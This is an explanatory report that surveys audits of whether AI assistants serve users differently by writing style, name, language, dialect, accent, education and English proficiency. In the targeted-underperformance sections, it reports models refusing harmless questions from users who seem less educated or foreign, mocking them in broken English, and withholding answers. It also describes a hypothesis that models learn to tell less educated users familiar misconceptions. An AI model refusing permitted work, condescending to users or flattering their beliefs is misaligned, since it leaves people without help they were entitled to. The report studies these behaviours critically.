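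In a second experiment, Van Koevering and Field added an instruction to sign the document with a common woman's or man's name. The name had no significant effect on any measure. In the table, the style columns average their results over women's and men's names, and the name columns average them over the two styles.

| | Women's style | Men's style | Woman's name | Man's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
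| Emails, words | 201 | 212 | 202 | 211 |
| Emails, school grade level | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Job applications, words | 284 | 284 | 283 | 285 |
| Job applications, school grade level | 13.3 | 13.7 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The grade levels differ by less than half a school year, though the paper's abstract calls the effects of style large. The abstract also says the answers to the women's style were shorter, but in this experiment the difference in length was not significant for any type of document. For emails, length differed almost as much by name as by style, and the difference by name was not significant either.

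The finding on names is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers used a test for unrelated samples even though each name was attached to the same requests. This makes small differences harder to detect. Even a paired comparison of 200 pairs of emails could reliably detect a difference only if one side had the simpler answer in at least about 60% of pairs. Eloundou and colleagues found 52%. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a name may simplify answers so slightly that only a very large audit can detect it.

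### Is the model copying the user's style?

The simplest explanation for the effect of style is mirroring, in which a casual request gets a casual answer whoever sends it. Van Koevering and Field tested this on GPT-4 in two ways.

They first measured how well a property of the request predicted the same property of the answer, and found only weak relationships. A request's readability explained 8% of the variation in the answer's readability for emails and 25% for job applications, and no measure of complexity explained more than 34%. They concluded that answers mirroring the style of requests could not account for the differences.

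That conclusion doesn't follow, because the difference between the two styles is small compared with the variation among answers. The requests for emails differed by 15 points in formality, and the emails GPT-4 wrote differed by about 3. If GPT-4 copied only a fifth of the difference in the requests, mirroring would explain the whole gap. A better test would check whether the two styles still differ after adjusting for the formality and readability of the request.

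In their other, more informative test, they counted how many hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives and words like "we" carried over into the answers. Some did, with GPT-4's emails averaging 1.5 hedges after requests in the women's style and 1.0 after the others. But these features together explained less than 1% of the variation in the emails' readability, so the easier text was not simply a result of repeated hedges.

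The rewriting may also have changed more than style. GPT-4's instructions for the women's version included using more pronouns, such as "she" and "her", and the rewritten request about the sailing instructor mentions "her passion for the water". The model could have reacted to that explicit mention of gender. In the women's version, another user's request for help writing an email to a professor became a request for guidance on how to write one, which is a different task. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites kept the original task, so changes of task were probably uncommon.

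A friendlier request may also get a friendlier preamble. When asked "Let's compose an email together", one model said it would be happy to help, then offered a draft. The researchers measured the whole response, so an opening like this would make the text seem simpler and less formal even if the email itself were equally good.

The women's style was also exaggerated. Raters gave those rewrites 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the men's style and 4.37 for real requests. The rewritten email requests averaged nine hedges each, though hedges are uncommon in real prompts. The effect on actual women is therefore probably smaller than in the experiment. The study did not compare requests that women and men had written themselves.

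Van Koevering and Field also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the style of the request and the gender of the name from the Llama model's internal activity. The probes identified style with up to 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with up to 71.7%. This fits the finding that style mattered more than names, but it doesn't show that the model treats style as a sign of gender, because a text full of "maybe" and "isn't it?" is easy to recognise without any idea of who wrote it. Both kinds of information were clearest in the same layer of the network. Van Koevering and Field interpret this in their abstract as a sign of shared mechanisms, but their analysis found the two to be largely independent within that layer.

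### Is plainer text worse text?

Readability formulas measure word and sentence length, not whether a document serves its purpose. A manager's email to a team is probably better if it is easy to understand. In a job application, though, the same plainness might make the applicant seem less qualified, as Van Koevering and Field fear.

GPT-4 read 105 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters and judged which writer in each pair seemed more competent, senior, smart and powerful. Most comparisons of competence and intelligence were ties. In the rest, GPT-4 rated the writer of the men's-style document more competent in 25 pairs and the other writer in 11. For "smarter", the counts were 28 and 13. Each split has about a 3% probability of arising by chance, which is not statistically significant after correcting for the four questions. The results for seniority and power were closer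 to even. The researchers call this check preliminary, and it doesn't include any emails.

A more convincing test would be to have recruiters or colleagues judge the finished documents without seeing the requests. If they preferred the documents produced from requests in the men's style, the gap would be a quality-of-service harm, whatever caused it. Users could avoid it by writing more directly, but Van Koevering and Field argue that this would put the burden on people who are already served worse. They suggest that developers train assistants to write for the document's reader instead of following the tone of the request. GPT-4's steady level of politeness suggests that models can do this.

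### Users who state who they are

The evidence on stated identities comes from smaller studies. In the career-advice audit by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, the models refused no one but varied their tone with the user's stated identity. But the audit asked only 30 questions per identity, so a model that refused 5% of one group's requests would have about a one-in-five chance of answering all 30.

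The differences in hedging may also be out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this newer model is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats. This is an overall result, so the remaining caveats could still be more common for some groups than for others.

Some differences by age are deliberate. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter limits for users known or predicted to be under 18, on topics such as sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. An audit that compares users with stated ages of 16 and 30 should find different answers to such requests, but a difference in the quality of algebra help would be harder to justify.

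On factual questions, stating an identity can also change how often a model is right, by an amount that differs widely between models.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between audits comes from how they signal the user's group. When Eloundou and colleagues put names in ChatGPT's memory, stereotyping was about twice as common across tasks as when they put the same names in custom instructions. A likely reason is that the custom instructions came with a message that the profile was irrelevant to almost every request. Stating gender openly also produced less stereotyping than giving a name. Changing the writing style changes the text the model answers, so it can affect the result even if the model infers nothing about the user.

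The amount of stereotyping also depends on how open-ended the task is. A request for a story may not specify the hero, setting or mood, so the user's name can influence each choice. A sum has one correct answer, which a capable model will give to everyone, so audits that rely on questions with fixed answers will tend to find little stereotyping. They are better suited to finding errors, which a study of stories would miss.

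Audit results may also depend on whether the assistant is advising someone or assessing them. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial or gender gaps by name when newer models rated or ranked job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. Those people were not the users, and a model that scores applicants evenly could still write different stories for users named Ashley and Anthony.

GPT-3.5 Turbo stereotyped more than its successors, and reinforcement learning reduced stereotyping in all four models that OpenAI tested before and after this training. But OpenAI's scores show no steady improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. The results on writing style come from models at least two generations older than these GPT-5 models, so auditors have reason to repeat the experiment on current assistants, preferably with requests that women and men have written for themselves.

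## What audits find by language, dialect and accent

The language, dialect or spoken accent of a question can affect the quality of the answer more clearly than the user's name does. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, that the quality of the model's output varies by language.

### How auditors measure a language gap

Auditors usually ask the assistant the same questions, with the same correct answers, in every language. According to the 2025 article *GPT-5* in MultiLingual, a language-industry magazine, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which professional translators had translated into 13 languages.

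Translation errors can make a model seem worse in one language than it is. Suppose a model answers 93% of four-option questions correctly in English and is just as good in Swahili, but 4% of the Swahili questions are translated so badly that it can only guess. Its Swahili score is then 0.96 × 93 + 0.04 × 25 = 90.3%, a false gap of 2.7 percentage points. Auditors therefore have a second speaker of the language check the translations, or translate them back into English and compare the result with the original. It also helps to look for questions that every model gets wrong in only one language.

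Even carefully translated questions keep their original subject matter, such as American law, which few Swahili speakers need. Some tests instead use questions that people wrote in each language, often for local school or professional exams. These are closer to what local users might ask, but they differ between languages, so a low score may only mean that the exam was harder. Translated questions are better for comparing languages, and local ones for deciding whether an assistant is good enough for a particular country.

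Anthropic uses both kinds of benchmark. Its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 reports 93.2% on GMMLU, a version of MMLU in dozens of languages; 92.9% on MILU, which covers Indian languages and draws on Indian exams; and 90.5% on INCLUDE, a collection of local exam questions. Each figure is an average over many languages, so a poor result in one of them could go unnoticed.

### Is the gap closing?

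Researchers call a language high-resource if there is plenty of digital text in it and low-resource if there is little. Models used to perform far worse in low-resource languages. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% on a set of easy science questions in English, 62.1% in Swahili, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so in Amharic the model must often have failed to pick any of the options. GPT-4o mini scored 42.7% in Amharic, still less than half its English score of 93.9%.

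Newer models have narrowed the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, scores models from 0 to 1 and compares them by release date. The average translation score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource ones. Some of the narrowing occurred because high-resource scores had little room to rise, but the low-resource gains are still large. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on low-resource translation.

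The strongest commercial models now show a small gap between languages on exam-style questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages. Five proprietary models scored 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six higher-resource languages, but still averaged 79% to 84% in those three. None of the other nine models averaged above 60% in the same three languages. Three of those nine were specialised medical models, with gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points, so a hospital that chooses a model because it was trained for medicine could get a larger gap between languages.

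The gap is wider when a model has to write in the weaker language. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translated a text through a sequence of languages and back to the first one, and a grader model scored the result. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on high-resource sequences and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The open model GLM-5 narrowly beat Gemini on an East Asian sequence, but the next-best model on the low-resource sequences, Qwen3.5, scored 64.4. Errors add up over a sequence, so these scores exaggerate what a user would lose in a single translation. They still suggest that answering multiple-choice questions in Swahili is easier for a model than writing good Swahili.

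Open models show the steepest decline. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), published in October, sorted languages into four tiers by the amount of digital text. On a test where guessing scores 50%, the base version of Gemma 3 27B got these results:

| Resource tier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Super high | 98.6% |
| High | 96.8% |
| Mid | 86.6% |
| Low or zero | 66.7% |

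All six model families scored between 60% and 69% in the bottom tier. Gemma's scores there varied between languages by about 22 points either side of the average, so it handled some of these languages well and others little better than chance. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in every tier, especially in lower-resource languages. Post-training may therefore widen the gap between higher- and lower-resource languages, perhaps because developers do most of it in major languages.

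*MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long texts, found that large open models matched closed ones in higher-resource languages but were clearly behind in lower-resource ones. This gap matters for fairness because organisations with little money, including many in countries where people speak low-resource languages, may depend on models they can download for free.

### What one sentence costs in two languages

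Two users can pay different prices for equally good answers because the tokeniser can use several times as many tokens for one language as for another. English dialects need similar numbers of tokens.

Most developers build the tokeniser with some form of byte-pair encoding, which works as follows:

1. A program converts a large sample of text into bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Tamil character takes three. At first, each byte is a separate token.
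2. The program finds the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often and merges them into a new token. In English, "t" and "h" soon become "th".
3. It repeats this many thousands of times. "th" and "e" become "the", and most common words end up as single tokens.
4. When a user sends a message, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order.

The tokeniser merges the character sequences that are most frequent in its sample of text. A language with a small share of that text gets few merges, so the tokeniser splits that language's words into fragments.

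The question "Where is the hospital?" typically takes five tokens in English, one for each word and one for the question mark. The Tamil version, "மருத்துவமனை எங்கே இருக்கிறது?", has 29 characters if vowel signs count separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) averages about 1.19 characters of Tamil per token, so the sentence would take about 24 tokens. Gemini averages 4.24 characters per token, so it would take about 7 tokens.

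The table applies these ratios to longer texts, assuming a price of $10 per million tokens, a speed of 60 tokens per second, and a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of 200,000 tokens.

| | English | Tamil, Gemini | Tamil, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the sentence | 5 | about 7 | about 24 |
| 1,000 answers, each 300 tokens long in English | $3.00 | $4.20 | $14.40 |
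| Time to write one such answer | 5 seconds | 7 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Text that fits in the window, in English tokens | 200,000 | about 143,000 | about 42,000 |

The price difference directly affects businesses that pay by the token, such as a clinic that runs a Tamil help service. People on a fixed subscription may notice only that answers are slower, or that the assistant loses the start of a long conversation sooner. The contrast between Claude and Gemini shows that the extra cost depends on the tokeniser as well as the language. But a developer can't easily replace a tokeniser after training, because the model has learned to work with its tokens. Audits that grade only the answers miss this disparity, although tokens are easy to count.

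### Voting questions in Spanish

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) found a large gap between English and Spanish in models' answers to practical questions about voting, although exam scores would suggest only a small one for a high-resource language like Spanish. Their September report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism, is titled *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* and covers six models and ten US states. For each state, they wrote 15 ordinary questions about matters such as registration and postal voting, and 5 that contained a misleading claim. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

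Before grading, the researchers used official sources to write a full answer, including deadlines and exceptions, to every ordinary question. A language model then flagged possible problems in the assistants' answers, and seven analysts assigned the grades. An answer that was right in substance still counted as incomplete if a voter who followed it might miss a deadline or be turned away.

Across the six models, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones, a gap of 16 percentage points.

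| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than 20 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 24 points |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 23 points |

Chance can't plausibly explain the overall gap. For each language, six models each answered 150 questions, giving 900 answers. Even if the six answers to a question carried no more information than one, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about 5 to 27 points. The drops for single models are less certain. Treating GPT-5.5's two sets of answers as independent samples gives an interval of about −1 to 15 points, so its gap could be zero, although a paired comparison might rule that out.

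About 64% of the decline came from answers that were incomplete or unclear. Outdated or false answers also rose, from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. "Can I vote by mail?" got an accurate and complete answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish, and Muse Spark gave such an answer in Spanish only for Arizona. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones or longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Some also translated electoral terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices.

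De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the models mostly leave out information they could supply, and that the gap is therefore unlikely to close by itself as models improve. An example from Utah supports the first conclusion. Voters there are supposed to write a four-digit identification number on a postal ballot, but officials can check the signature if the number is missing. When asked directly about the number, models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. In 36 answers to related questions, they mentioned the number only 9 times and the signature check only 4 times. These counts combine the two languages, so they don't show whether models omit such information more often in Spanish.

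Differences in web search may partly explain the gap. Only a third of answers that cited no source were complete, and among Spanish answers that cited none, fewer than a tenth were. The researchers suspect that the models had not searched the web for these answers. On the misleading questions, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% of English ones. If models also search less often for ordinary questions in Spanish, developers could reduce the gap by changing when the product searches, without retraining the model.

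Models rejected the false claims in the misleading questions almost equally often in English (91% of answers) and Spanish (89%), probably because journalists had already debunked many of those claims. The size of a language gap therefore depends on the task as well as the language.

The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, disputes or lawsuits, so the scores are probably lower than they would be nationwide. They reached five of the six models through APIs, which may lack the election safeguards that companies add to their consumer apps. This could lower the scores in both languages, but it would affect the gap between them only if the safeguards worked better in one language.

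Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on tests of seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. The Spanish tests covered four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. Of the Spanish answers about voting, 32% were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. This measure doesn't separate refusals from technical faults. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

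Two years earlier, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported that 52% of Spanish answers from five leading models contained inaccurate information, compared with 43% of English ones. The 2026 error rates of 18% and 12% are much lower, but the questions and marking rules were different, so the comparison can't show how much the gap has changed.

### From judging dialect speakers to answering them

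Early audits of dialect measured a model's judgments of the person who wrote a text. Hofmann and co-authors (2024) tested five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using Matched Guise Probing, a method named after experiments in which people hear the same speaker in two accents and rate each voice as if it belonged to a different person. All the models are now old, the paired tweets they used differed in more than dialect, and the study did not test whether an assistant would give the writers good answers.

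Fleisig and co-authors (2024) came closer to measuring fairness toward the user. According to Harvey and colleagues, Fleisig's team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 texts in ten varieties of English, including Nigerian, Jamaican, Indian, Irish and Scottish English, and asked native speakers of each variety to rate the replies. The raters saw more stereotyping, demeaning content and condescension in replies to the less prestigious varieties. Native speakers are well placed to notice condescension, which a grader model could easily miss. But, as with the tweets, nobody had written these texts as requests to an assistant.

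A user may also want an assistant to write in a dialect, such as for dialogue in a script. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared the grammar of 272 real interviews with African American speakers to that of imaginary ones written by three older models. The models used particular features too often or too rarely. "Ain't" appeared in about 85 of every 10,000 sentences in the real interviews, 254 in Gemma 2's and fewer than 1 in GPT-4o mini's. Llama 3 used the habitual "be", as in "he be doing too much", 14% as often as real speakers. The invented life stories often featured absent fathers, gangs and escape through basketball. The prompt asked for a life story from an African American speaker, so the stated race, rather than the dialect, may have led to these stereotypes.

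### The Rufus audit in full

Harvey and colleagues audited Amazon's shopping assistant without access to the model or its instructions, by typing prompts into the phone app from a new account. They began with 30 questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers ask, such as "What do I need for cold weather golf?" and "Where is my order?" A rule-based program rewrote each question in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. These five versions and the standard English one each appeared in four forms, from ordinary punctuation to lower-case text with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts.

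The researchers marked answers by hand as "unsure" and/or "incorrect". An answer was "unsure" if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed not to have some information, and "incorrect" if Rufus said something false or, when asked about a particular product, failed to point to the relevant text on the product page. In one incorrect answer, Rufus took a mistyped "OLED TVs" to mean "Olde TVs" and described their vintage look.

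Incorrect answers were significantly more common for African American, Indian and Singaporean English than for standard English. Unsure answers were also significantly more common for Indian and Singaporean English. All five differences had p-values below 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons. Appalachian and Chicano English showed no significant differences, though the program had left many of the Chicano prompts unchanged.

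Typos widened the gaps. Both faults were most common when a prompt combined a dialect with typos, and Singaporean English with typos got significantly more incorrect answers than standard English with typos (p < 0.05). Rufus could often interpret a mistyped question in standard English but had more trouble when the grammar was also unfamiliar. Testing only on text without typos would therefore understate the gap for people who type quickly on a phone.

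The clearest failure was on prompts that left out the verb "to be". The 144 prompts behind that finding appear to be versions of only six product questions, so error rates might differ somewhat for other products. Training Rufus to handle this construction would probably help many users, as Harvey and colleagues suggest, but it wouldn't fix the errors in Indian English, which normally keeps the verb.

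They also ran an automated audit on a copy of Rufus, made by giving GPT-4o mini a set of instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. Across 1,620 prompts, the copy also gave unsure answers more often when the prompt was in dialect. It matched the real Rufus on whether an answer was unsure for over 90% of identical prompts, but two systems that both rarely give unsure answers will agree most of the time by chance. The copy had no access to Amazon's product pages, so it could not reproduce the most serious failure.

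### Accents in spoken questions

An assistant that takes spoken questions can also fail by misrecognising the words. In 2020, Koenecke and her co-authors found that five commercial speech recognisers had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, September 2026) audited two assistants that take speech and reply in speech, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. A speech generator read 120 short texts in 24 artificial voices, which combined two genders, three age bands and four accents. Each voice read every text in four delivery styles, making 11,520 trials per assistant. The assistant answered a comprehension question about each text, and a program checked its answer against the correct one.

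| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The gaps between the best-served and worst-served accents were 5.7 and 4.8 points. In both cases, the Mandarin-accented voices got about 1.9 times as many wrong answers as the General American ones. Gaps between age bands were smaller, at 3.2 and 2.5 points. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested these gaps by shuffling whole voices between groups. This is the right method because thousands of clips from one voice are not independent evidence. The p-value was below 0.001, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

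The replies also changed when the same words were spoken in a different voice. On a scale where 0 means the voice has no effect and 1 means changing it affects the reply as much as changing the text, gpt-realtime-2 scored 0.23 and gemini-3.1-flash-live scored 0.19. The measure covers the pitch, loudness and speed of the spoken reply as well as its content, so some of the change could come from the assistant matching the speaker's tone.

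The artificial voices are the main weakness. They let the researchers keep the words identical, which is nearly impossible with recordings of real conversations, but one Google program generated all of them. If it renders a Mandarin accent less clearly than real speakers do, the audit will overstate the gap. OpenAI's assistant showed the larger gap, so the result isn't only due to testing Google's assistant on Google's voices, but both assistants could have struggled with the same unnatural sounds. The audit could also understate the gap, because the researchers regenerated any clip that a speech recogniser transcribed badly, which may have removed some of the hardest accented speech.

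The researchers compared the artificial voices with 60 hours of real conversation, and the group differences matched well (a correlation of 0.86). They ran this check on open speech models whose internal activity they could examine. They did not play the real recordings to the two commercial assistants, so the size of the gap for real speakers with these accents is still unknown.

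## What audits find by education, English proficiency and experience with AI

An assistant may give someone a worse answer because of information about their schooling or command of English, even when their question is clear. It may also respond to everyone in the same way but still help people new to AI less, because they make vaguer requests or miss errors in the answers. Auditors need different methods to find these two problems.

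### The targeted-underperformance study

The best-known evidence of unequal treatment, now old, comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). The study put a short user biography before multiple-choice questions and left the questions unchanged. It used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. It tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

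The main experiment used introductions from four fictional users. Sharon is a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and Anika is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who apologises for her English. Jimmy is from a small town in Texas and says he "didn't get much schoolin'". Alexei fishes and mends old cars in a Russian village, and has little schooling and limited English.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. On SciQ, only Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users. Overall, accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

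Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% of questions with no user biography. Neither trait alone had this effect. The rate was 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreigners no more often than they refused questions with no biography. One SciQ question asked which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. Without a biography, Claude answered "nuclear". When the biography described a less educated Russian, Claude said it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music.

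The researchers read the refusals and marked 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users as condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. Some of Claude's replies imitated broken English or a rural accent. A few of the mocking replies still gave the right answer, such as one that told a user named Alexei in broken English that the diagram was a bar graph.

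### How far the biographies can be trusted

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. Jimmy differs from Sharon in dialect, region and hobbies as well as education, so any of these could have changed the answers. A smaller experiment in their appendix deals with much of this objection. It used pairs of biographies with very similar wording and identical hobbies, which differed only in education. These are the percentages of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly:

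| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

The result for Claude is well supported. Its accuracy fell slightly for the less educated American and by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, though some of that loss may come from refusals, which count as incorrect. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this experiment, although it lost 2 to 3 points on SciQ with another set of less educated biographies. Llama 3 got worse with every biography and did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so the presence of any biography seems to have interfered with its answers. On TruthfulQA, however, it did better for the less educated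 Iranian than with no biography.

Claude's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell for some foreign users but not others. Given anonymised biographies of real doctoral students, it scored 81% to 82% for Chinese users and 72% to 76% for Iranian users, compared with 78% when given no biography.

The test format is another weakness. The models were told to reply with only an answer choice, but most users want an explanation, and its quality could be better or worse than a multiple-choice score suggests. All the questions were in English, so the study can't show whether Alexei would have fared better in Russian. Few people introduce themselves as Alexei does, though an assistant with memory may hold similar details about them.

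The study appeared in the proceedings of a major AI conference in January 2026. The next month, an MIT News article described it as a finding about "leading AI models", although the models were by then about two years old or older.

### Tests on later models

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (*Who's Asking?*, 2025) ran a similar test with more kinds of questions, including two sets that require the model to write its own answer. They described the user in a sentence that suggested a basic, intermediate or advanced reading level. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was for advanced readers than for basic ones.

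| Questions | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 2.1 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PubMedQA (medical research, yes/no/maybe) | 9.8 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| GPQA (advanced science, multiple choice) | 3.4 | −0.5 | 5.2 |
| TabFact (true or false, from a table) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Only three of the 15 gaps are statistically significant, and all three favour the advanced reader: Claude 3 Sonnet's on SimpleQA and PubMedQA, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on GPQA. The pattern is therefore weaker than in the earlier study, but it still appears in a newer model. The descriptions give "a young student" as the example of a basic reader, so the models may have been reacting to age.

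Low-status users sometimes got better answers. Claude 3 Sonnet was more accurate for beginners, such as a pupil preparing a science project, than for senior experts on TriviaQA, SimpleQA and PubMedQA, but less accurate for them on GPQA.

Akpinar and colleagues also found that a biography unrelated to the question could by itself greatly reduce a model's accuracy. With randomly chosen descriptions, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 87.6% to 60.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by only half a point and DeepSeek-R1's did not fall. All the models tested had an instruction to answer objectively, so a product without one might do worse. One of the six models wouldn't tell a professional swimmer who invented the hovercraft, because the question seemed unrelated to swimming. This suggests another explanation for part of the 2024 result, since a question about amniotic eggs fits a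 neuroscientist's biography better than a village fisherman's. It can't explain the whole result, because Claude 3 Opus still showed a gap when the hobbies matched.

A user's social position can also affect how models interpret emotions. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with a profile of the user in memory. Each profile had an advantaged version, with money and good connections, and a disadvantaged one. The questions were about other people, such as how Kevin would feel about an unexpected promotion, so the user's profile should not have affected the answers.

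Six models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, by 1.3 to 5.2 points, and one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, was 6.9 points more accurate for disadvantaged users. The other eight showed no significant gap. For some models, having any profile in memory affected accuracy more than the choice of profile did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% with an advantaged one and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one. The profiles varied in family, wealth and connections together, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of education. The newest models in these two studies date from 2025, so the results may not apply to current assistants.

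### When the user's own English is weak

In ordinary use, a model has to work from a user's limited English itself, not from a biography that mentions it. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) studied this using real requests for writing help, originally written in Chinese. A language model translated each request into English several times, with different levels of skill in five areas: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. The researchers then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models. A grader model scored the answers from 1 to 5, using a good translation of each request as a guide to what the user had meant.

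Better English generally led to better answers. Each extra point on a four-point skill scale raised the answer's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points, depending on the skill. Going from the bottom to the top of one scale would add roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

Content and mechanics (spelling and punctuation) had the largest effects. The effect of content is partly to be expected, because the lowest level calls for vague, underdeveloped requests, which any reader would struggle to answer well. In a further comparison of requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers, and organisation had almost no effect. Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities such as vocabulary, but in their own results, spelling and punctuation affected answer quality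 more than vocabulary did.

The answers seldom repeated the errors in the requests, but they tended to have weak content, organisation and vocabulary when the requests did. Someone who asks for help with an email because their English is limited may therefore get a correctly spelled email that is still thin or poorly organised.

The requests were artificial, and the grader's scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with two human raters' scores. All the original requests were in Chinese, so the results may differ for speakers of other languages. The study is still closer to ordinary use than audits that give the model a user's biography, because only the writing itself indicates the user's group.

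### Why a model might answer some users worse

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference data may be part of the cause. If raters don't know the answer to a question, they may prefer the reply that confirms what they already believe. A reward model trained on their judgements could learn that people who seem less educated like to hear familiar misconceptions, and reinforcement learning would train the assistant to supply them. This would fit the lower scores on TruthfulQA. It explains the SciQ results less well, because SciQ has ordinary science questions, and it doesn't explain the refusals.

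Models may also learn social prejudice from text written by prejudiced people. Research shows that native English speakers tend to judge non-native speakers as less intelligent and less trustworthy. If Claude learned this prejudice, that might explain why it reacted so strongly to users who were both foreign and less educated.

The refusals are easier to explain as excessive caution toward apparent novices. Claude told one user that a question seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village, and that it didn't want to mislead them by guessing. Developers train models to avoid misinforming people, and Claude may have learned to withhold answers from users who seem unable to check them. Akpinar and colleagues found similar behaviour in 2,000 cases where an unrelated biography had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of these cases, models claimed not to know the answer,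 and in 229 they deliberately withheld it because of the user's apparent intentions.

In 35 of those cases, the model mistook the user's identity for its own. The same confusion may explain some of the mockery in the 2024 study. When asked about investing, Claude replied in broken English that "in my village" people didn't worry about such things, as if it were Alexei. This would still offend a user, but the remedy is to make the model keep track of who is speaking rather than to correct a prejudice.

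None of these explanations has been tested directly, which would require training models with and without the suspected cause and comparing them.

### A simpler answer or a less accurate one

If a ten-year-old asks why ice floats, "water spreads out when it freezes, so ice is lighter than the same amount of water" is a good answer. "Ice floats because it is cold" is just as easy to read but wrong. A readability formula doesn't measure that difference, and a grader that rewards technical detail might mark both answers down. Auditors can avoid these problems by listing the facts an answer needs before they collect any answers, then checking for those facts separately from reading level.

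Simpler answers need not be less accurate. In tests by Akpinar and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used plainer language and more examples for basic readers on TriviaQA, and its accuracy was almost the same as for advanced readers. On other questions, the Sonnet models sometimes failed because they steered basic readers toward easier material instead of answering.

Omissions are harder to judge because some are harmless. An explanation of a medicine can safely leave out how the drug works in the body, but not that it is dangerous with alcohol. Anthropic found that Claude tends to match the education level of the request, so it is worth checking whether its answers to simply worded requests still include essential warnings.

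### What separates newcomers from experienced users

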